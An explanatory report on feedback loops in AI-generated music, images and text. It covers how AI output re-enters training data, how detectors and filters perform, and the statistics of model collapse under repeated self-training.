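# Feedback loops when AI systems train on and consume AI-generated music, art and writing

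## What the loops are and how they differ

A feedback loop in AI-generated music, art and writing occurs when works made by AI systems affect what AI systems make later. In the best-known case, a developer trains a new model on an old model's output. Other loops need no training: a listener keeps one of two AI-generated songs, a program scores a thousand poems and discards most of them, one model rewrites another's output, or bots play a track until a streaming service starts to recommend it. These loops feed back different things, and they may differ in how they affect the works' quality, their variety and whether people like them.

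The loops mattered little while machine-made works were scarce. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) dates the change in music to early 2023, when systems that turn a written description into a recording first became usable tools. Full songs with vocals followed, first from companies such as Suno and Udio and then from models that anyone could download.

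### How a generative model makes a work

A generative model is a program that learns the patterns in a body of works and produces new works. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) gives the standard statistical definition. The works in a collection come from an unknown probability distribution, $p_{data}$, in which common kinds of work have a high probability and unusual kinds a low one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until the model's own distribution, $p_\theta$, is close to $p_{data}$. Sampling means drawing a new work from $p_\theta$, and two draws from the same prompt usually differ.

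Models usually generate a work in steps. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Some music models do the same with tokens that represent short pieces of sound. MusicGen, released in 2023, uses 200 tokens for each second of audio, each from a table of 2,048 entries, so a thirty-second clip takes 6,000 tokens. Other music and image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, a method called diffusion.

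The tails of a distribution are the rare works, styles and phrasings at its edges, such as a pop song in 7/8 time. Any one of them is improbable, but there are a great many of them. How often they turn up depends partly on a setting called temperature, written $\tau$. If the model gives token $i$ the raw score $z_i$, the probability of drawing it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

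At a temperature of 1, a language model samples the next word using the probabilities it learned. Suppose these are 70%, 25% and 5% for three possible words. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 88%, 11% and 0.5%, and at 2 they become 54%, 32% and 14%. At 0, as *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes, the model always takes the most probable token. Low temperatures therefore cut rare material from the output even when the model has learned it perfectly well. Xie and Hu point out that if this output becomes training data, the rare material is missing before the next model's training begins. Diffusion models have a comparable control, the guidance weight. Raising it makes the output follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety.

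### How preference training steers the output

A model that is good at imitating the works it was trained on will produce typical works, which are often mediocre. Many developers therefore add preference training. Modrzejewski and colleagues list 25 song generators from 2025 and 2026, and developers reported preference training for 11 of them.

The usual tool is a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two outputs people would prefer. Its makers collect pairs of works with a human verdict on each pair and fit a score $r$ to them. In the formula that *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025) gives, the probability that people prefer work A to work B is

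$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

A lead of one point thus means that people choose A about 73% of the time. The developer then adjusts the generator to raise its average reward, minus a penalty $\beta$ times the distance between its new distribution and the one it started from, $p_{ref}$. The exact solution to that problem has a simple form:

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{ref}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

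If the original generator was equally likely to produce songs A and B, and A scores one point higher than B, the new generator produces A 2.7 times as often as B when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 times as often when $\beta$ is 0.1. A weak penalty can therefore turn a mild majority preference into near-exclusion of everything else, although real training stops short of the exact solution. The formula also cannot introduce songs that the original generator could never produce, because a song with zero probability under $p_{ref}$ still has zero probability under the new generator.

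Some developers skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained this way. Its developers took about 500 prompts, wrote four sets of captions and lyrics for each, and sampled four songs from every set. Music experts ranked the songs, and the developers selected the pair with the widest gap from each group of four. They used about 2,000 such pairs to train the model on the experts' preferences.

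### One song, five routes

A user might ask a song generator for a ballad about a night ferry and get two versions. One has a piano and four beats to the bar. The other happens to be a slow waltz with an accordion, a combination the generator rarely produces. The user keeps the waltz, calls it "Night Ferry" and uploads it to a streaming service. From there it can affect later AI output in five ways.

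| Route | What goes back | Do any model's parameters change? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer puts the song in a training set | The work | Yes, in the model that trains on it |
| A person picks it over another version | A choice | Only if a developer trains on the choices |
| An AI judge scores it | A score | Only if the score guides training |
| Another model takes it as input | The work, or a description of it | No |
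| Bots and recommenders raise its play count | Plays, rank and money | Not in the generator; the recommender may update |

Music already has a clear example of the training route. In *Muse*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an open song generator on 116,489 songs made by Suno's V5 model, with lyrics from one language model and style descriptions from another. They filtered the audio only by length, dropping songs shorter than two minutes or longer than six. A song like "Night Ferry" in that collection would have passed on its accordion along with any flaws in the singing, because the team did not screen the audio for quality. Developers who repeat this step over many generations risk model collapse, in which models lose rare features first and variety and accuracy later.

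A choice carries much less information than a recording, but a company can collect choices in enormous numbers. Suno generates two versions of every song, and according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026), it uses signals about which one the user preferred to learn what people enjoy. The company trained v6, its September 2026 generation of models, from scratch on licensed recordings and user data, which it says consists of preferences, not uploaded audio. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) adds that v6 also uses lessons about preferences from the earlier models. In a suit of 18 September 2026, Universal and Sony allege that Suno exploited their recordings through the outputs and preference signals of its older models. Campbell (2026), in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, summarises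 this as a "roundabout way" to train on unlicensed music. No court had ruled on the claim by late October. Technically, choices do carry something of the old model forward, because users can choose only between songs that the old model generated. At a lower temperature, both ferry songs might have had a piano, and the user's choice would not have shown a liking for accordions.

An AI judge can stand in for the user. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) describes a music generator whose training pairs came from automatic measures of audio quality, match to the prompt and musical consistency, which cost less than human annotation. In the tightest version of this loop, a model scores its own outputs, a design that *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) credits to Yuan and colleagues. A single judge applies the same mistake to every song, whereas human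 listeners' mistakes differ from person to person and partly cancel out. If a developer uses the scores only to discard weak candidates before anyone hears them, the generator doesn't change, but the public hears a narrower selection of its output.

When a model takes a work as input, how much of the work gets through varies. *Beyond Artifacts* (2026), a study of how to detect synthetic songs, used one model to reduce each of 1,000 pop songs to a short prompt with its genre or mood, tempo, duration, key, language and time signature. It then sent the prompts to eight music generators. "Night Ferry" would remain a waltz, since the prompt includes the time signature, but would probably lose its accordion. Other hand-overs keep the audio. In *Introducing v6*, Shulman (2026) suggests that Suno's customers take surprising results from its v6-wild model and bring them back into the standard v6 for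 refinement.

Plays influence what music gets generated less directly. A recommender, the software that ranks tracks for each listener, may treat early plays as a sign of interest whether people or bots produced them, and then recommend the song to more listeners. This doesn't train the generator, but it affects what uploaders ask it to make. Someone whose waltz earns royalties while their ballads earn none will ask for more waltzes.

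In practice the routes combine. The user's choice put "Night Ferry" on a streaming service, where a developer may later collect it for training. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) analyzes such mixtures mathematically, with several models that train on real data, on raw output from themselves or each other, and on output that people have selected. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) distinguish more broadly between the closed technical loop of retraining and an open social loop, in which people reuse machine-made phrases and so change the culture that later models will learn from. The social loop can run even while the models' parameters stay fixed. They cite as an early sign of it a study by Yakura and colleagues, which found that words typical of chatbots had become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release.

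### Quality, variety and liking

Complaints that AI output is "getting worse" can mean that its quality is lower, that it is less varied, or that people like it less. Quality can be judged from a single work, for example by whether the singing in a song is clear or slurred, but variety can only be judged across a collection. How much people like the output also depends on the audience, so it can fall because the audience has changed, even if the model hasn't.

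Stories from language models can be high in quality but low in variety. Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, note that evaluators often find such stories more pleasing than human ones. To test how alike the stories are, they took 44 prompts and short human stories from a Reddit writing forum and gave the same prompts to ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced. Annotators read a reference story and chose which of two others had the closer narrative. When the reference came from a model, and the candidates from a human and a different model, they picked the model's story 91% of the time. An automated comparison of the whole pool matched most models with their own second story in 80 to 90% of cases, but matched humans with another human in only 31%. This second comparison sets each single model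 against many human authors, but that concern applies much less to the 91% figure, which measures similarity between different models. The experiment involved no retraining loop, so the stories were already alike before any loop could make them more so.

Variety can also rise while quality falls. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) raised the temperature of a small model, OLMo-7B, from 0.5 to 2. The wording grew steadily more original, but past a certain point quality dropped so far that the text no longer met the paper's definition of novelty, which requires both originality and quality. Thennal and Hatzel found that temperature did little to reduce the sameness of plots. The two results are compatible because temperature acts on one token at a time, so it can change a story's wording a good deal without changing its plot.

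Movement away from what people like is harder to detect, because the score meant to measure liking may no longer track it. *TuneJury* (2026) presents a reward model for music and reports the results of tuning two generators on it. Both gained reward. One also moved closer to a reference set of real music and matched its prompts better, while the other, which had started with the higher reward, got worse on both measures. These checks were also automatic, so they can point to a possible problem with listeners' reactions but don't measure those reactions. Conversely, a generator could produce clean, varied recordings in a style that hardly anyone wants to hear.

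Suno now sells one music model for quality and another for variety. It describes v6 as reliable and polished, and v6-wild as less predictable. Its product chief, Jack Brody, explained in Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models* that musicians are "often not looking for the single best output".

### The model, the company and the audience

It also matters whose aims a loop serves. A model's nearest thing to an aim is the quantity that its training increased, either the probability of the training works or a reward minus a penalty. The company or uploader behind the model wants income, and different sources of income favour different songs. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026) quotes a staff note in which Robert Kyncl, the head of Warner Music, promises artists a share of what Suno's more than 2 million subscribers pay to make songs.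 An uploader on a streaming service earns from plays, and earns as much from a bot's play as from a person's until the service notices. Audiences want music, art or writing that is worth their time.

The person who picked the waltz was both the kind of customer Suno serves and the song's first listener, and had asked for a song about a ferry a minute earlier. Someone who hears "Night Ferry" in a playlist hasn't asked for such a song. A company that trains on customers' picks learns what satisfies people who make songs, whose taste may differ from that of people who only listen.

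## How AI-made works get back into training data

Before "Night Ferry" can enter a training set, someone has to publish it where software can reach it, a developer has to copy it, and the copy has to pass the filtering done before training. Text and images mostly reach developers through the open web, while music is more likely to come through streaming catalogues, licensing deals and music generators' own websites. Outsiders can measure much of this process for text, less of it for images and very little of it for music.

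### Text

Developers usually start with the open archives of Common Crawl, a US non-profit that has scanned public websites since 2008. They extract the main text from the pages, discard junk and duplicates, and train on the rest. Some selection happens before the pages are scanned. The machine-learning researcher Yarin Gal told Communications of the ACM that people don't post everything a chatbot writes for them, and tend to leave out text that is false or makes no sense.

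*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of this archive contains AI text. The researchers used all 71 scans published between January 2019 and August 2026. For each scan, they sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. They took every site in the top tier and a random sample from each of the others, then picked random pages within each site. Without the tiers, a random sample would have missed nearly all of the few hundred most-linked sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. They kept the 5.1 million pages that had at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words, and weighted them to match the make-up of the whole archive.

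They then ran AI detectors on the pages. Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text, so the share of pages they flag can be well above or below the true share. Suppose a detector catches a fraction $s$ of AI pages and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of human ones. If the true AI share is $\theta$, the flagged share $r$ is given by the first equation below, and rearranging it gives $\theta$:

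$$r = \theta s + (1-\theta) f, \qquad \theta = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

The team found $f$ by running the detectors on scans from before 2022, when the web held very little AI text, and counting every flag as a mistake. Their main detector, an open model from Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in those scans. They found $s$ using collections of texts whose origin they knew, in one of which the detector caught 72% of the fully AI-generated English texts. At those two rates, if the detector flags 27% of a set of English pages, the estimated true share is about 33%. The full model also lets the false-alarm rate vary with a page's language, length, tier and type of domain, and adds a second detector for pages containing English.

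By August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained AI text, with a 95% interval of 22.9 to 24.4%. This total includes pages that a person wrote and a language model revised. The share was close to zero before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Kind of page | Estimated share with AI text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
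| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most-linked tier of sites | 11.6% |
| Least-linked tier of sites | 27.5% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

Nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text since December 2021 came from the two least-linked tiers of sites, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The amount of AI text a model learns from therefore depends on how its developer weights the archive. A training set that favours widely linked sites will contain less AI text than the archive as a whole, and one that favours long pages will probably contain more.

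The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Nobody has a large set of recent web pages whose authorship is certain, so the team took this rate from test collections, in which much of the AI text came from 2023 models. They left out one collection because Pangram had trained its detector on related texts. Including it would have raised the apparent detection rate from about 73% to 90% and lowered the estimated AI share by roughly a fifth, which is far more than the width of the published interval. The second detector does little to guard against such an error because it barely separated AI pages from human ones in the team's own model. Other known errors lower the estimate, since the two detectors tend to miss the same AI texts and any AI writing in the pre-2022 scans counts as human. The study leaves out short posts, pages behind logins and much of social media.

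Studies of newly published pages give higher figures. Visokay and colleagues cite the firm Graphite, which found that nearly half of new English-language articles were written mainly by AI, and that this share stayed roughly steady from early 2025 to early 2026. A steady share of new articles can still raise the total, because each scan contains more pages from the AI era than the last. A steady share wouldn't explain why the total has been rising faster, but articles are only one kind of page, so both findings may be right.

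### Images

Image datasets have also drawn on the web archive Common Crawl. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes how the organisation LAION built LAION-5B, a set of 5.86 billion captioned pictures. LAION searched Common Crawl's pages for image links and paired each link with its alternative text, the description a web page supplies for people who can't see the picture. Stability AI trained early versions of its Stable Diffusion image generator on LAION's data. An AI-made picture on a website today could enter a new dataset in the same way, and its caption need not mention AI.

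Little is known about how much AI imagery current generators were trained on. Developers have become more guarded about their data since artists and researchers criticised LAION. Stability AI disclosed only that the training data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, included "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data", without giving amounts.

Stock libraries, which sell ready-made pictures, give a better view of what is available. The photographer Robert Kneschke has tracked Adobe Stock, one of the largest. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports his figures of 8.5 million AI images in May 2023, or 2.5% of the library, and 313 million in April 2025, or about 48%, alongside 342 million photographs. Adobe disputes the percentage, but its statement to PetaPixel gives no other figure. Kneschke also reports that Adobe was accepting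 more than 29 million AI images a month in early 2025 and limited uploads that May. By then, photographers had begun to complain of mass rejections, often with the explanation that the library already held similar pictures.

A buyer can exclude AI images from a search, but the filter works only if the images are labeled correctly. In *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* (2025), a thread on Adobe's user forum, one reply recommends the filter and says it leaves more than 434 million items. In March 2026, another user replied that most of the remaining illustrations still seemed to be AI-made. One complaint isn't enough to tell how often the labels are wrong, but a developer who filtered training data by label would also miss any mislabeled AI images.

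Adobe trained its image generator, Firefly, partly on AI-generated images from its own stock library. It launched Firefly in 2023 as a "commercially safe" alternative to Midjourney, a rival generator trained on pictures scraped from the web. Most of Firefly's training data came from Adobe Stock. Bloomberg Government's *Adobe's 'Ethical' AI Firefly Used Rivals' AI Images for Training* (April 2024) reported that the data included AI-generated images, some of them from rivals such as Midjourney. According to The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*, AI-generated images made up about 5% of the data and came from contributors selling them on Adobe Stock. Adobe replied that it moderates every upload, but an AI image can pass the checks it described, which look for trademarks, recognisable characters and artists' names.

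Adobe knew about these images. iMore quotes an employee who reportedly wrote that they improved the training set and that "we decided to include this content". Shibu reports in *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney* that Adobe even paid training bonuses to contributors who had submitted AI images. Adobe marketed Firefly as different from models trained on scraped pictures, but Firefly learned indirectly from some of those pictures. A licence settles who may use a picture but doesn't show how the contributor made it. Adobe Stock has also changed a great deal since then. Kneschke's count implies that nearly half of a training set drawn at random from the library in April 2025 would have been AI-made.

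### Music

Music has no public archive like Common Crawl, and most of the evidence comes from company statements, contracts and lawsuits. Suno says it trained v6 on its users' preferences and not on audio they uploaded, but Music Business Worldwide reports that its terms of service give it a perpetual licence to use both what customers submit and the songs they generate, including to improve its models. Suno's *Privacy Notice* also defines "content" to include generated songs, and ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, records a clause that lets Suno train on users' content. Suno could therefore train a future model on "Night Ferry" itself without asking the person who made it.

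Suno has not disclosed how much licensed music or user data went into v6, and its product chief, Jack Brody, declined to give Engadget specifics about how the models work. More is known about its earlier training data, because Suno admitted in a court filing of 1 September 2026 that it had obtained audio from YouTube. Suno retired its older models when it launched v6. According to Axios, its settlement with Warner had required it to shut down its original model and build a new one on licensed material.

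The licensed catalogues may contain AI-made songs too. Brody told Music Business Worldwide that rightsholders manage the licensed data and that Warner decided which music to hand over. Suno is also adding recordings from Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore, which distribute music for independent artists. Axios reports that, as recently as April 2026, Believe was blocking songs made with Suno. Any Suno songs that Believe had already distributed, or failed to recognise, could now reach Suno as licensed music. Neither Suno nor its partners describe a check for such songs in the coverage of the launch by Axios and Music Business Worldwide.

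Udio has licences from Universal, Warner, the independent-label agency Merlin and the publisher Kobalt. Under its agreements, customers can't download the songs they make or release them elsewhere. This "walled garden" makes it harder for Udio's output to reach other companies' training sets, though it wouldn't stop Udio from training on the songs itself. Music Business Worldwide doesn't mention whether Udio does this in its account of the deals.

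Songs on a public website are easy to collect. Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music*, gathered the prompts, lyrics and tags of 101,953 songs by repeatedly reading the "new songs" playlists on the Suno and Udio homepages between May and October 2024. Udio stored lyrics in the same field whether a person or an AI had written them, so anyone training on those lyrics couldn't have separated the two. Some prompts seemed to come from an automated service, since they contained unfilled template placeholders. Suno's terms forbid customers to train other AI systems on its songs, as ConductAtlas records, but don't make the songs harder to copy.

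### Filtering out AI-made works

The simplest way to filter out AI-made works is by date. Nearly all text from before 2022 is human-made, so a developer can avoid most AI-generated text by using nothing later. The training data will then lack any events, slang and musical styles that came afterwards. A record label's back catalogue is also mostly human-made but lacks recent music. A licence for new releases fills that gap, but does not guarantee that the artists made them without AI.

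For newer works, a developer can look for evidence of origin. A provenance record is information attached to a file about who or what made it, and is easily lost when someone copies or converts the file. A watermark is a signal that a generator hides in the work itself, so it is more likely to survive. Suno has committed to watermarking its audio and to fingerprinting, which recognises copies of known recordings. These methods help only with generators whose makers take part, and the developer needs access to the tool that reads the watermark or matches the fingerprint.

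Detectors don't need the cooperation of a generator's developer, but they have to handle images from unfamiliar generators and damaged copies, both of which are common online. *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes a test set of about 1.3 million AI images and as many real ones, designed to check how well detectors handle both. Researchers train a detector on one generator's images and test it on another's, or on images they have blurred, shrunk or compressed.

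The error rates from the web study show what a detector can achieve as a filter. Suppose a developer runs the open Pangram model on 1,000 English-only web pages and deletes every page it flags. On the study's estimate, 328 of the pages contain AI text. The detector misses 28% of these, so 92 survive. It also deletes 4.5% of the 672 human pages, or about 30, and keeps 642. The AI share of the remaining pages is

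$$\frac{92}{92+642} \approx 12.5\%$$

The filter cuts the AI share from about a third to an eighth. It works much worse on pages that combine English with another language, where its false-alarm rate is 28.5%.

| Out of 1,000 pages | English only | English and another language |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with AI text | 328 | 202 |
| AI pages that survive the filter | 92 | 57 |
| Human pages that the filter deletes | 30 | 227 |
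| AI share of the remaining pages | 12.5% | 9.0% |

In the bilingual case, the developer deletes more human pages than AI pages. These figures are approximate, because the 72% detection rate comes from fully AI-generated texts, while the page counts include edited ones. Visokay and colleagues found that human pages wrongly flagged as AI cluster on particular websites, apparently because the detector reacts to page templates, so a filter could remove most of a site with no AI writing. For text in other languages, the detector caught only 36% of AI writing.

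Some detectors are better, such as Pangram's commercial model, which flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. It missed an estimated 13% of AI texts in the same English test collection, based on how its errors overlapped with the open model's. At that rate, filtering the pages in the English-only example would leave about 43 AI pages, or 6% of the remainder, and remove almost no human pages. But Pangram charges by the word, and a single Common Crawl scan holds more than a billion usable pages. The study's researchers could afford to run it on only a small sample.

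A filter's mistakes are also hard to correct, because nobody is likely to review each deleted page. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI. A prize committee can investigate the case, but a filter working through a billion pages would drop the story without investigation.

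Another approach is to test whole batches of text. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, measure three features of a batch: how varied its vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. AI text tends to have a narrower vocabulary, fewer rare phrases and less disagreement. The method puts the three numbers in a vector $f(C)$ and measures its distance from the average for human text, $\mu$:

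$$s(C)=\sqrt{(f(C)-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(C)-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ records how much the three features normally vary in human text and how closely they vary together. A deviation therefore counts for more in a feature that is usually stable, and overlapping features aren't counted twice. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the developer removes the most suspicious parts of the batch until the distance falls below it. Errors on individual documents partly cancel out in a large batch, but the method still needs a sample of text from before generative AI to define what is normal.

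In small experiments, the score correctly ranked batches by how much AI text they contained, even when the text came from model families that the team had held back. Myakala and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the data to check whether the filtering was worthwhile. At that scale, the AI text hadn't reduced the model's accuracy, so there was no lost accuracy for the filter to recover. They also found that removing more text than was AI-made was risky, and a developer who doesn't know the true amount could easily do this.

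### Contamination and deliberate use

All these filters are meant to catch contamination, which is AI output that developers include in a training set unintentionally. Many developers also add synthetic data on purpose. They know which model and prompts produced it, and they can check it before use and decide how much to include. They usually lack this knowledge and control with scraped AI text, though people have at least chosen to publish that text, and it comes mixed with human writing. Whether either kind of data harms later models depends largely on how much human work remains in the training set and how well someone has checked the AI output.

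Yunzhen Feng, then a doctoral student at New York University, told Communications of the ACM about some ways to check AI outputs. A developer can have a model rate its own outputs, then delete the low-scoring ones or keep only the best of several attempts. Ratings from several models or from people can improve the selection. Developers can't use these checks on AI text they haven't recognised as AI-generated.

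The AI-generated images in Firefly's training data fall somewhere between the two. Adobe didn't generate them or choose their prompts, and contributors submitted them hoping to sell them. But Adobe knew they were there and decided to keep them. The developers of the song generator Muse went further by training only on Suno's songs. Deliberate use gives developers a chance to check the data, but Muse's developers barely screened the audio.

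## How repeated training on its own output narrows a model

Muse's developers trained one model on Suno's songs. If someone trained a third model on Muse's songs, a fourth on the third's, and so on, each model would learn about human music only through its predecessors. This sequence is called a self-consuming loop. In the simplest version, called replacement, each training set contains only the previous model's output. Few developers would build a commercial generator this way, but replacement shows most clearly how a loop destroys variety.

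*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known definition of model collapse, which has two stages. In early collapse, the model starts to lose the tails of the original data distribution, meaning its rarer cases. By late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety.

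### How a rare style disappears

Suppose that one song in 1,000 is an accordion waltz like "Night Ferry", and that a model has learned this share exactly. A developer generates 1,000 songs to train the next model. Each song has a 99.9% chance of being something else, so the chance that the sample contains no accordion waltz at all is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

If the next model's training set contains no accordion waltzes and the model reproduces the frequencies in that set, it will never generate one. Later models won't either if each learns only from songs that its predecessor generated.

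A style that survives the first round can still disappear in a later one. One sample might contain two accordion waltzes, the next sample one, and the sample after that none. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how this risk builds up. Let $c$ be the number of works in that style in the original collection. If the style is rare, the chance that it has gone after $k$ generations is close to

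$$e^{-c\,g_k}, \qquad g_1 = 1, \quad g_{k+1} = 1-e^{-g_k}$$

The number $g_k$ falls from 1 in the first generation to about 0.17 in the tenth and 0.02 in the hundredth. The formula gives these chances of losing a style:

| Works in the style at the start | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 14% |

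A style with ten times as many works lasts roughly ten times as long, so Suresh and his co-authors expect common words and phrases to survive a very large number of generations. But much of the variety in a collection consists of things that appear only once or twice. If half of a 1,000-song collection consisted of 500 styles with one song each, the first generation would lose about 184 of those styles. The surviving 316 would appear more often, so on average unusual songs would still fill half the collection. Someone who checked only the proportion of unusual songs would miss the loss.

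If the loop runs for long enough, every song ends up in the same style. Shumailov and colleagues show that a style's chance of being the last one left equals its share of the original collection. If accordion waltzes made up one in 1,000 of the original songs, they would be the last style left in an average of one in 1,000 runs of the loop.

Real generators do more than copy frequencies. A neural network that has learned accordion polkas and piano waltzes may be able to combine them into an accordion waltz, even though its training set contained none. The calculation is a good guide to what small samples leave out, but it overstates how permanent the loss is.

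### How a range of values shrinks

Other features, such as tempo, vary along a scale. Suppose the tempos in a collection follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ (the average squared distance from the mean). A very simple model of tempo would be a bell curve fitted to $n$ songs from the collection. Each new generation would then fit another curve to $n$ songs produced by the previous generation.

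The standard method, maximum likelihood, uses the sample's own average, $\bar{x}$, as the new mean. It then takes the average squared distance from $\bar{x}$ as the new variance. But $\bar{x}$ lies in the middle of whatever songs the sample happened to include, so those songs are closer to it than to the true mean. The fitted variance therefore comes out slightly too small on average:

$$E[\hat{\sigma}^2] = \sigma^2 - \mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \sigma^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

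With 100 songs per generation, the expected variance falls by 1% each time. After 100 generations, $0.99^{100}$ of it remains, or about 37%.

Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$. The correction keeps the average variance constant across runs, but Shumailov's and Suresh's teams both prove that the variance of a run still goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while in a few it grows enough to keep the average constant. After 100 generations of 100 songs each, the median run has about 36% of its original variance left, even with the correction.

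The mean also moves, because each sample's average differs from the previous mean by a random amount. These shifts get smaller as the variance shrinks and eventually stop. Without the correction, the loop ends with every song at the same tempo, typically about as far from the original mean as a randomly chosen song would be.

This process is slow when the samples are large. Suresh and colleagues find that a bell curve fitted to $n$ samples in each generation takes roughly $n$ generations to collapse. A generator trained on a million songs would need about a million generations to lose most of its range of tempos in this way, far more than any developer will train. If large models narrow within a few generations, something other than sample size must be responsible.

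### Limited models and imperfect training

Finite samples are one of three sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues identify, and Xie and Hu use the same list in their review. Another is limited capacity, which means the model may be too simple to represent its data. If a collection contains ballads at 70 beats per minute and dance tracks at 140, a single bell curve fitted to both would peak at about 105, so the model would generate many songs at a tempo that hardly any human had used. If this were the only error, the damage would occur only once, because the second model's training data would already follow a bell curve, which that model could represent perfectly.

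The third source of error is imperfect training. Even a model that could represent its data exactly may fail to do so, because the training method or the quantity it optimises favours certain solutions. If every generation uses the same method, they may all err in the same direction. A model with greater capacity can fit the true distribution more closely, but it can also fit the accidents of one sample and pass them on.

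A larger training set doesn't necessarily reduce these errors, or the effect of developers deliberately generating the training data with settings that favour quality.

### Why sampling for quality speeds up the loss

The effect of a low temperature builds up when a loop repeats it. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 turned probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% for three possible next words into 88%, 11% and 0.5%. Suppose the next model learns these new figures perfectly and its developer also samples at 0.5. The output is then 98.4%, 1.6% and 0.003%. A third round gives the leading word 99.97%. In general, if each model learns without error, the probabilities after $k$ rounds follow

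$$p_i^{(k)} \propto p_i^{\,1/\tau^{k}}$$

An infinite training set wouldn't slow this down at all, since the calculation already assumes perfect learning.

Image generators have similar controls. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, treat these controls and the hand-picking of good images as forms of a single thing, sampling bias. They describe its strength with a number $\lambda$, where 1 means unbiased sampling and 0 means always producing the most typical output. For a bell curve, $\lambda$ multiplies the variance of the samples, so the expected variance after $k$ generations is

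$$\sigma^2\left[\lambda\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\right]^k$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, only 35% of the variance remains after ten generations, even if each training set contains a million works. Without the bias, a loop with only 100 works per generation would take about 100 generations to lose that much variance.

The same bias protects the quality of individual works. Because the variance falls quickly, the mean has less time to drift. With 100 works per generation and $\lambda = 0.9$, it typically ends 0.29 standard deviations from where it started, compared with one standard deviation under unbiased sampling. The biased loop therefore ends up repeating something close to the original average, rather than something arbitrary as the unbiased loop does. A listener might find one song from the biased loop perfectly good, and would have to hear several to notice that they sound alike.

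### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues ran their main text experiment on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, tiny even then. They fine-tuned the model, which means they trained the finished model further, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model predict the 64 tokens that followed each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to fine-tune the next model. They repeated the process for nine generations and ran each version of the experiment five times.

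The researchers measured the damage by the model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real articles. When later generations kept none of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, perplexity rose only slightly. However, the models in that version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained articles may not account for the whole difference.

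One prompt was about the builders of medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a muddled passage on Revival architecture. By the fifth generation, the continuation was a long list of languages, and by the ninth it was a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

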